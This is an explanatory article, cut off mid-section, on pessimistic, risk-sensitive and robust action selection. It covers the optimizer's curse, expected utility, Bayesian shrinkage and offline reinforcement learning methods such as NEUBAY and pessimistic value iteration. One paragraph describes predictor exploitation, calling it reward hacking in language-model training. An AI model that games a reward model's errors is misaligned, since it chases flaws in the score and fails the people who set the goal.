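# Pessimistic, risk-sensitive and distributionally robust action selection

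## How choosing the highest predicted value goes wrong

Pessimistic, risk-sensitive and distributionally robust action selection are three families of rules for choosing what to do when the consequences are uncertain. Researchers in finance, operations research, control engineering and machine learning developed them as alternatives to the standard rule, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A pessimistic rule values an action at a low estimate consistent with the data. A risk-sensitive rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A distributionally robust rule ranks actions by their expected value under the worst probability distribution in some plausible set. All three address weaknesses of the standard rule, which favours actions with overestimated values and can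 rank an action highly despite a small chance of disaster.

### The expected-value rule and its predictors

Choosing actions by expected value is the default almost everywhere that machines make decisions. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) describe it in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* as by far the most common framework in robotics, and Murphy (2024) opens his account of sequential decisions in *Reinforcement Learning* with it, calling it the maximum expected utility principle.

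For a single choice the rule needs only a list of payoffs and their probabilities. Most systems act many times, though, and what they do now changes what they can do later. The usual model of this is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a set of states, such as the positions of a vehicle or the conditions of a patient;
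- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards matter over roughly 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99, over roughly 100.

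The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth what the best action earns at once, plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads. Suppose a worn machine can run for another day, earning 4, with an even chance of breaking down for good (value 0) or staying worn. Alternatively its owner can repair it, earning nothing today and having a sound machine worth 10 tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, repair is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Running is worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 9) = 8.05, because the owner could still repair the next day if the machine survives. The worn machine is therefore worth 9 and the best policy repairs it, although running pays more today.

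When the probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess at the values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guess converges to the true values.

In practice the probabilities and rewards are seldom known, so a system has to learn a substitute from data. This can be a value function, a world model that forecasts the next state and reward, or a reward model that scores results. Here, "predictor" means any learned model that the system uses to value an action. The maximum in the Bellman equation is then taken over predictions, each with some error.

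### Chance and ignorance

A payoff can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates with a gambler choosing among roulette wheels. The ball lands at random, and the gambler can't remove that uncertainty however long they watch. This is outcome uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric. The gambler may also not know the probabilities that govern each wheel, and watching does reduce that uncertainty. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty.

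The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analysis. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state, after which the outcome can be known. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction is clear only within a given model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual division contains contradictions and proposes a replacement. Doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate fits neither category, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls it ontological uncertainty. For example, a gambler who has narrowed each roulette wheel down to a few possible mechanisms may still be wrong about all of them if the croupier cheats.

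The distinction is useful for choosing actions, even if it is relative, because the two kinds of uncertainty require different remedies. More trials can settle which model is right but cannot make a known gamble safe. The expected-value rule does not use this distinction. It averages over outcomes within each model, then over the models, and ranks actions by the resulting number.

### Selection favours overestimates

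Smith and Winkler (2006) named the first weakness in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of 0. Ben-Haim (2019) works through this case in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the three values independently, and the estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate, which overstates that option's value by 0.85 on average.

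The overestimate comes from taking the largest of the three estimates, not from a mistake in any of them. The largest is below zero only when all three are, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the chosen option looks better than it is seven times in eight. More generally, if F(v) is the probability that one estimate is at or below v, then the probability that the largest of n independent estimates is at or below v is F(v) to the power n. The largest estimate therefore tends to be higher when n is larger. The figures below show how the average overestimate, in standard deviations of the estimates, grows with the number of options. Those for up to ten options come from Smith and Winkler, and the one for fifteen comes from *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022).

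| Number of equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.74 |

The average overestimate keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching about 3.2 for a thousand options. These figures assume normally distributed errors. If large errors are more common than that, the overestimate can grow much faster. It is also proportional to the noise, so three options with estimates ten times as noisy give an average overestimate of 8.5.

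Options of equal worth are the worst case, since there is nothing real for the estimates to pick up. Still, the winner's average error cannot turn negative when the options differ. Ben-Haim's proof takes two steps. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j)

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than j, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than V(i). Because the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term averages zero or more.

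The curse fades as the options move apart, but more slowly than the original 2006 paper reported. The paper gave figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and an error in the simulation made the overestimates too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in their *Correction to* the paper. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Some lecture notes, including Ben-Haim's, still reproduce the old table.

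A decision-maker can be disappointed without having chosen badly, as in the three-option case, where all the options were equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an inflated estimate of what the decisions are worth, and that the decisions themselves may be the best available on the evidence. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, also distinguishes between the error in the winner's estimated value and the regret from the choice, and shows that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

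That reassurance fails when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled with the exact number of coins it holds, 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die has been added to the number on each label, so the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these are above 50, and the highest-estimate rule selects the box marked 60, which holds five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, describes the same problem among charities, where a more uncertain intervention can rank above a better one.

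This matters a good deal for learned predictors, because their estimates are rarely equally noisy for all actions. If each trial of an action has standard deviation σ, the average of m trials has standard deviation σ/√m, so an estimate from 4 trials is ten times as noisy as one from 400. A search for the highest prediction therefore tends to pick actions with little data, and searching more candidates gives more of them a chance to be greatly overrated. Choosing actions because the predictor overrates them is called predictor exploitation. When the predictor is a reward model, as it often is in language model training, this is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

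The overestimate of the chosen action's value comes from errors specific to individual actions, so it is smaller when errors are positively correlated across actions. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's value is overestimated on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the overestimates and underestimates cancel and the average error is zero. For example, an oil company comparing ways of developing one field may well misjudge how much oil it holds, but that error raises or lowers the estimates for all the plans together.

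Some evidence of the effect's size comes from real decisions. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives, in which costs overran by $2.77 billion in total. They estimate that selection accounts for most of the overrun and systematic bias for only about 24%. Such bias, which arises when promoters are too optimistic or shade their figures, is the usual explanation for overruns. The split rests on a statistical model, since nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost, but it suggests that honest forecasting alone would not prevent overruns. Smith and Winkler propose keeping the expected-value rule but correcting the estimates by Bayes' rule before comparing them.

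In a Markov decision process the overestimate also compounds, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum at every state and uses the result to compute the values of earlier states. Murphy calls this maximisation bias and gives a two-state example in which actions with a true average payoff of −0.1 appear to have a positive payoff. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the mechanism by adding zero-mean noise to the action values inside the update. When the update took the maximum over actions, learning was faster but the values settled above the true optimum. The noise had little effect when the update averaged over the policy's actions instead.

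Suppose every state offers three equally good actions, and each update uses their values plus fresh, independent noise of standard deviation 1. Taking the maximum then adds 0.85 on average. The excess e in the values satisfies e = γ(e + 0.85), so e = 0.85γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the excess is 7.65, nine times the error from a single choice. With γ = 0.99, it is about 84.

### Averages conceal rare disasters

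Perfect estimates would remove the optimizer's curse but not the second weakness, which concerns gambles with known odds. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be content to ride in a self-driving car after being told that, on average, it does not crash. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) makes the more general point that an expectation was never designed to measure rare harmful outcomes, and that people usually require a machine to be safe in rare circumstances too.

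A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 50 with probability 0.05 has an expected value of 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. A second gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.999 and loses 2,990 with probability 0.001, also has an expected value of 7, as does a certain payment of 7. The rule of choosing the highest expected value is therefore indifferent among all three. Someone who takes the first gamble thousands of times and can absorb each loss will earn about 7 per round, so the average describes their results well. It is a poor guide to the second gamble for someone whom a single loss of 2,990 would ruin, because they could not keep playing to make up the loss.

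One objection is that the payoffs must be wrong, and that ruin should have a larger negative value. Majumdar and Pavone accept that reshaping the costs can introduce some sensitivity to risk, but warn that it easily becomes "cost function hacking" and that careless shaping can make a robot behave irrationally. They also reject extreme caution, since a car whose only aim was never to crash would never leave the garage. They accept that using expected cost is justifiable when the distribution of costs has no long tail, as is the case for a real class of problems.

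Rare disasters are also hard to see in data, so one action can have both weaknesses. Someone who tries the first gamble twenty times has a 36% chance of never losing. Their average result is then 10, and the action looks risk-free.

### Three actions

A small example will serve to compare the rules. A system must choose one of three actions, A, B or C.

| Action | Evidence | Payoff | Expected value |
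|---|---|---|---|
| A | fully known | always 5 | 5 |
| B | well studied | 10 with probability 0.95, −50 with probability 0.05 | 7 |
| C | barely tried | 14, 14, 14 or −6, according to four equally credible models | 9 |

B has only outcome uncertainty. Its odds are known, so a thousand more trials would not change the 5% chance of losing 50. C has model uncertainty, because three of the four models predict a value of 14 for it and the fourth predicts −6. The average is 9, with a standard deviation of 8.66 across the models. More trials of C would show which model is right, if the system had the chance to run them.

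Even the amount of uncertainty in C depends on how uncertainty is defined. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that some definitions measure model uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree, and others by how many plausible models remain. If new data ruled out two of the three models that put C at 14, one model predicting 14 and one predicting −6 would remain. The number of plausible models would fall from four to two, but their disagreement, measured by standard deviation, would rise from about 8.7 to 10.

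The expected-value rule compares only the expected values, 5, 7 and 9, and picks C. If the fourth model is correct, the system gets −6 from C, when it would have got 5 from A.

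## The case for maximising expected value with better estimates

Defenders of the expected-value rule answer that C may well be the right choice, and that the rule's failures come from its inputs. They would correct inflated estimates with better statistics, and replace payoffs that understate how bad ruin is with a better measure of what outcomes are worth. Once both inputs are sound, they argue, an extra penalty for risk or ignorance only distorts the decision.

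### The axioms behind the rule

The best-known argument for taking an average comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they derived it from four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles with known odds:

- completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent;
- transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N;
- continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M;
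- independence: if L is better than M, then a chance p of L (and otherwise N) is better than the same chance of M (and otherwise N).

Anyone whose preferences meet all four acts as if maximising the expected value of some function u of the outcomes, which economists call a utility function. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit.

Independence is the most disputed condition. Suppose someone tosses a coin and chooses between L and M if it lands heads, but gets N if it lands tails. Their choice doesn't affect what they get on tails, so N seems to give them no reason to change their ranking of L and M. A rule that ranks options only by their worst outcomes can violate independence, because if N is bad enough to make up all of those outcomes, the rule no longer distinguishes L from M.

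In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the argument to choices where nobody supplies the odds. Preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a probability for every event as well as a utility function. Someone with such preferences averages over the four models of C as they average over the two outcomes of B, and has no separate aversion to model uncertainty. Economists call this ambiguity neutrality.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that different axioms, which combine a weaker form of independence with an aversion to unknown odds, lead to ranking actions by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites this result among the arguments for pessimism. The disagreement is then about whether not knowing the odds is itself a reason to prefer one action to another,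 which a proof from axioms cannot settle.

### Aversion to risk as a curved utility function

An agent that maximises expected utility can still be averse to risk. If each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is concave, and the agent prefers receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble. A common choice is exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R), where a smaller scale R means more aversion to risk. An agent with scale R is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble with an even chance of winning R or losing R/2.

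The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain payment that is exactly as good. For exponential utility it is

CE = −R · ln E[exp(−x/R)]

where E averages over everything uncertain, including which model is right. For C at scale 20, the average is 0.75 × exp(−0.7) + 0.25 × exp(0.3) = 0.710, and −20 × ln 0.710 = 6.85. The three actions compare as follows.

| Action | Expected payoff | Certainty equivalent, R = 20 | Certainty equivalent, R = 10 |
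|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | −3.4 | −20.5 |
| C | 9 | 6.85 | 4.46 |

The rule picks C at scale 20 and A at scale 10, with the switch at a scale of about 11.3. B ranks last at both scales because of its 5% chance of losing 50. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore turn down both gambles without a separate penalty for risk.

But the curve can lead to strange choices when stakes vary. At scale 10, an agent with exponential utility rejects an even chance of losing 7 or winning any amount, because 0.5 × exp(0.7) exceeds 1. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that every concave utility function has a similar problem. Under such a function, anyone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

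Defenders of expected utility can accept this and conclude that turning down such small bets is a mistake. A machine that makes thousands of minor decisions should then be almost risk-neutral about each, and its utility function should curve sharply only near ruin. But someone has to specify that function over the whole range of outcomes, and Majumdar and Pavone warned that this kind of shaping by hand could make a robot behave irrationally.

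### Shrinking noisy estimates

For overestimated values, the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the true values are likely to be. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution for each true value, and the decision-maker ranks options by the posterior means. If the true values have a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has normal noise with standard deviation s, then

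posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] · (V − m)

Shrinking an estimate towards the prior mean multiplies its distance from that mean by a fraction between 0 and 1, which is smaller for noisier estimates. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 3 with noise of standard deviation 3 is multiplied by 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and shrinks to 0.3. An estimate of 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and shrinks only to 0.8. The second option now has the higher expected value, although its original estimate was a third as large.

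Shrinkage differs from pessimism because it also raises low estimates. An estimate of −3 with noise 3 moves up to −0.3, whereas a pessimistic rule would lower it further. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinkage corrects the expected payoff but doesn't change the ranking. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* therefore expects the method to change few decisions, mainly those where a confident estimate competes with a higher but less certain one.

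The ten boxes of gold coins are such a case. Someone who expects a box to hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would estimate that the box labelled 60 holds about 49 (treating the dice noise as normal). The accurately labelled box, with 50, then has the higher expected value.

If the prior and the noise levels are right, choosing the option with the highest corrected value does not bring the curse back. Another commenter objects that it should, because the corrected values are estimates too. But the posterior mean is the average true value given all the original estimates, and the decision-maker chooses on the basis of those same estimates. The choice therefore adds no new information, and on average the chosen option is worth its posterior mean.

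The harder problem is where to get the prior. A hierarchical model estimates it from the options. If the estimates for a hundred projects vary only slightly more than noise would explain, the projects' true values must be close together, and the model shrinks the estimates strongly. Andrew Gelman notes that he used this approach in an article a year after Smith and Winkler. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model designed for sets of experiments. It combines an overall scale with a separate factor for each experiment, so the amount of shrinkage can vary between experiments.

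More data also help, and data on the options that look best help most. A third commenter recommends putting most of the effort into checking whether the apparent winner is as good as it looks, but would still penalise any uncertainty that remained at the final choice.

### Trying an action and adapting

Suppose the system makes ten choices instead of one, and C has the same payoff each time. It can try C once, continue if the payoff is 14 and switch to A if the payoff is −6. Its total is then 140 with probability 0.75 and −6 + 9 × 5 = 39 with probability 0.25, an average of 114.75. Always taking A gives 50, and always taking C gives 90 on average. Even with exponential utility of scale 10 over the total, trying C first has a certainty equivalent of 52.9, so a system that would refuse C as a single gamble now has reason to test it.

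*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded decisions and cannot try new ones during training. The records usually fit many Markov decision processes, which differ only in the outcomes of unrecorded actions. Given a prior, the records determine a posterior probability for each process, and the Bayesian objective is the policy's average return across the processes, weighted by these probabilities.

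At deployment the system is in one of these processes but does not know which. This situation is called an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden part is the identity of the true environment. Each new observation changes the probabilities, so the best policy depends on the history as well as the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy that ignores this history can be far worse.

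*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver whose records cover the main roads well and a shorter side street poorly. A pessimistic policy stays on the main road, while an adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if conditions are unexpected. The paper describes the adaptive approach as treating unseen actions as uncertain, rather than inherently bad or reliably good.

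Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains several value functions and, during use, gives less weight to those whose predictions fit poorly with what happens. In one test, an agent had to identify from an image which of four doors was unlocked. A fixed policy that chose the wrong door kept trying it, while the adaptive policy could often escape even when only one value function had identified the right door. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V succeeded in new mazes 79% of the time and a conservative version 75%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. With 200 training mazes, the success rates were 31% and 23%.

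The gains were small on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. APE-V scored 0.7 to 4.2 points higher than SAC-N, a pessimistic method, on four of the five datasets in the main comparison and 3.3 points lower on the fifth. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets seldom leave several distinct hypotheses open, so APE-V has little to adapt to. APE-V is also an imperfect test of the Bayesian view, because it trains its value functions with SAC-N, which takes the minimum over several predictions.

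### NEUBAY: offline learning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) provides a purer test. It begins with two slot machines, or arms. The training data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data gives similar predictions for the first arm, but its predictions for the second differ about ten times as much.

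A policy with a large enough penalty for disagreement always pulls the first arm, however good the second is. The Bayesian policy has no penalty, so it tries the second arm and uses the results to choose the better one. If the second arm is worse, the policy loses a little reward while finding out. For example, using 10 of 100 pulls on an arm that never gives a reward loses 5 of an expected 50 rewards. If the second arm gives a reward 90% of the time, a policy that never tries it misses an expected 40 more.

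Applying this to robots required handling the overestimates that penalties normally suppress. A system that plans with a learned world model simulates H steps, adds up the predicted rewards and adds the learned value of the final state, discounted by γ to the power H. This final value is the most prone to overestimation, because the maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select values that are too high. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer simulations therefore reduce the overestimate, but they also let the world model's errors accumulate.

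Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), limits those errors in several ways. It trains 100 world models and uses a single one throughout each simulation. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each network, limits how far one prediction can move the state. A simulation stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Uncertainty still restricts how far the system relies on its models, although it never lowers the value of an action.

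Simulations commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps, whereas earlier methods typically used 1 to 20, and this length was decisive. When Ni and colleagues stopped simulations earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns.

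NEUBAY was compared with conservative methods on 33 datasets. Higher scores are better, and an expert policy scores about 100. For the robot arm and maze tasks, the results below compare NEUBAY with the best method that also learns a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
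| D4RL robot arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the highest average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. But the best conservative method had a higher average on every benchmark. NEUBAY was most often among the best methods on medium-quality data with moderate coverage (5 of 7 datasets), less often on low-quality data (5 of 11), and least often on medium-quality data with narrow coverage (3 of 15), where the records include few alternatives to the usual actions.

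Complete algorithms differ in many design choices, so Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY while keeping everything else the same. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But the right penalty could greatly improve the score on an individual dataset, such as one with a hopping robot, where the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied between datasets.

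The evidence that adaptation itself produced these scores is weaker. A version of NEUBAY without memory, which saw only the current state, scored 75.8 instead of 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, but scored slightly higher than NEUBAY on NeoRL, 66.8 against 64.7. Removing memory had a far larger effect in the four mazes where the policies succeeded at all, reducing the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

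The way settings were tuned also weakens all these scores as evidence about offline learning. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by measuring performance in the true environment, which a system with only recorded data could not do. This is common in the field, including among the methods they compared with NEUBAY.

### Whether worst-case guarantees favour pessimism

Pessimistic methods often come with a proof that they are close to minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule does much better on its hardest problem. Xiao and colleagues show that this guarantee does not single out pessimism. In their setting a learner has a fixed number of recorded payoffs for each of several arms and must choose one arm for good. It takes the arm with the highest value of

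average recorded payoff + α/√n

where n is the number of records for that arm. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives a neutral one and a positive α gives an optimistic one. Regret is the amount by which the chosen arm's true average falls short of the best arm's.

For a broad range of α on both sides of zero, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible, because the least-tested arm determines how hard the hardest problem is. Pessimism fails when that arm is better than its estimate, optimism fails when it is worse, and neither supplies the missing data. No rule is close to the best on every problem either. If a rule does well on one problem, there is another on which its regret grows without limit relative to the best rule's as data accumulate.

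Pessimism still has an advantage on typical problems. In simulations with two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won half the time. As the number of arms grew, with a random subset of them well tested, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100%. This is because pessimism works well as long as one of the well-tested arms is good, while optimism works well only if the records rule out the bad arms. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal if regret counts for less on problems where the best arm's value is hard to predict. The neutral and optimistic rules do not have this property.

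However, the neutral rule in these results ranks raw averages, so its losses are not evidence against a rule that shrinks the averages first. The true averages in this setting lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in a single record can have a standard deviation of 1. With a prior of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, the estimate for an arm with a single record of 2 shrinks to 0.62, which a well-tested arm can beat. A Bayesian can also use the prior to reflect how the records were produced. If a competent operator produced them, the frequent actions are probably good.

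### Wrong priors, poor ensembles and trials that end badly

All of this depends on the prior. In the shrinkage example, the noisy estimate of 3 falls below the careful estimate only if the prior's standard deviation is below about 2.03. With a standard deviation of 10, it shrinks only to 2.75 and again exceeds the careful estimate, which stays at about 1. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the noisy option is worth 0.3 on average, so most of the overestimate remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same point about any prior that is flatter than the true distribution, and recommends a hierarchical prior. That works when there are many comparable options, but helps little with an unprecedented action.

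The weights on the models matter in the same way. C has the highest expected value only if the fourth model, which predicts −6, has a probability below 35%. Above that, B's expected value of 7 is higher than C's. A defender of maximising expected value can reply that cautious rules also depend on judgement, since someone must decide how large a penalty to apply or which models count as plausible.

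A second danger is that the ensemble may approximate the posterior poorly. Ghosh and colleagues concede that in most applications nobody can compute the posterior over environments accurately. If the system's ensemble omitted the fourth model, C would appear certain to yield 14, and no utility function would make it less attractive. A penalty based on disagreement within that ensemble would not help either, because the remaining models agree. When the ensemble includes a model that predicts the bad outcome but gives it too little weight, a penalty can help, which is one possible explanation for the hopping robot's improvement.

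The Bayesian response is to build better ensembles. Reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 65.9, so the quality of the posterior approximation matters. Ni and colleagues suggest that NEUBAY's weakness on narrow datasets may also come from current limits in modelling the posterior. Future methods may overcome those limits, but an engineer with narrow data today would often do better with a conservative method.

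Learning by trial also depends on the system surviving the trial. Suppose that in the ten-round example a payoff of −6 ended the sequence. Trying C would still average 0.75 × 140 − 0.25 × 6 = 103.5, well above the 50 from A. But with exponential utility of scale 10, the certainty equivalent of trying C would drop from 52.9 to 7.9, which is below 50, so the system would choose A. A system that maximises expected utility can therefore reject a trial that cannot be undone, provided that its models include the bad ending and its utility function gives that ending enough weight. The benchmarks hardly test this, since a simulated robot that falls over starts a new episode. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting uncertainty penalties back.

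## The case for penalising actions the data do not support

A system that can keep experimenting corrects its own overestimates, because it takes the overrated action, receives a lower payoff than estimated and lowers the estimate. Underestimates last longer, because the system avoids the action and collects no more data on it. Algorithms that learn by trial therefore often add a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions.

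Offline learning reverses this asymmetry. If the estimate for an action is too high, the system tends to choose that action, and no new data can correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does harm only if the action was worth choosing. Advocates of pessimism conclude that an offline system should subtract a margin from its estimates, where a system that can experiment would add one. An adaptive policy such as APE-V can still correct itself during use, but only after it has made a mistake.

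### How one record can mislead earlier choices

Suppose a system makes two moves, with all rewards between 0 and 1. The first move, left or right, always succeeds and earns no reward. On the left, the only action has an average reward of 0.6 over 10,000 records. On the right, there are two actions. One has an average reward of 0.4 over 10,000 records, and the other has a single record, with a reward of 1.

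The maximum in the Bellman equation sets the value of the right-hand state at 1, so the system goes right. Its model of where each direction leads is exact, so the error comes from one record of a later action. If that action's true average reward is 0.3, the system gets an average of 0.3 when it could have got 0.6.

Such errors have more chances to occur in longer problems. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that with more steps it becomes harder to have enough records of every state and action.

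### A lower confidence bound for a single choice

The simplest pessimistic rule replaces each average with a lower confidence bound, which is the average minus a margin that shrinks as records accumulate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, supplies the margin. For n independent payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that the recorded average exceeds the true average by b or more is at most exp(−2nb²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for b gives

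b = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and b is about 1.224/√n. The three actions in the example then score as follows.

| Action | Records | Recorded average | Margin | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.588 |
| Right, common | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.388 |
| Right, rare | 1 | 1 | 1.224 | −0.224 |

The rare action's bound is below 0, the lowest possible payoff, so its single record guarantees nothing. It would need nine records, all with a payoff of 1, for its bound to exceed that of the action on the left.

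A 95% bound for each action is not enough when there are many actions. Among 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 99.4%, and the search may well select an action whose bound has failed. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces 1/δ with 2A/δ, where A is the number of actions and the 2 allows for errors in both directions. With 1,000 actions, this increases the margin only from 1.22/√n to 2.30/√n.

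A short proof shows what the rule achieves. Write r for an action's true average, m for its recorded average and b for its margin. Let * be the best action and c the one with the highest lower bound. If every recorded average is within its margin of the truth, then

r(\*) ≤ m(\*) + b(\*) = [m(\*) − b(\*)] + 2b(\*) ≤ [m(c) − b(c)] + 2b(\*) ≤ r(c) + 2b(\*)

The second inequality holds because c has the highest lower bound. The system therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action, however poorly the records cover the others. For the rule that takes the highest recorded average, the same reasoning only limits the loss to b(\*) + b(c), and b(c) can be large.

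Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 0. Each payoff has normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the worse action has only one record. Choosing the action with the highest average recorded payoff picks the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however many records the better one has, and the chance approaches 16% as those records accumulate. With Chen and colleagues' margin for normal noise, set for 95% confidence, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

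### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the method to problems with H steps, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it makes four calculations:

1. For every state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) for the uncertainty in that estimate.
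3. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result that exceeds the number of steps left to that number.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and pass that result back as the state's value.

In the two-move example, the left-hand state gets a value of 0.588 and the right-hand state 0.388, so the system goes left.

The guarantee requires only that, with high probability, the penalty Γ is at least as large as the error in the unpenalised estimate for every state, action and step at once. When this holds, the penalised estimate is never above the value the same calculation would give without error, and never more than 2Γ below it.

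To show why this helps, Jin and colleagues split the loss of the chosen policy, compared with the best one, into three parts that add up exactly:

- spurious correlation: how much the estimates are too high, on average, along the path that the chosen policy follows;
- intrinsic uncertainty: how much the estimates are too low, on average, along the path that the best policy would follow;
- optimisation error: how much higher the estimates are for the best policy's actions than for the chosen ones.

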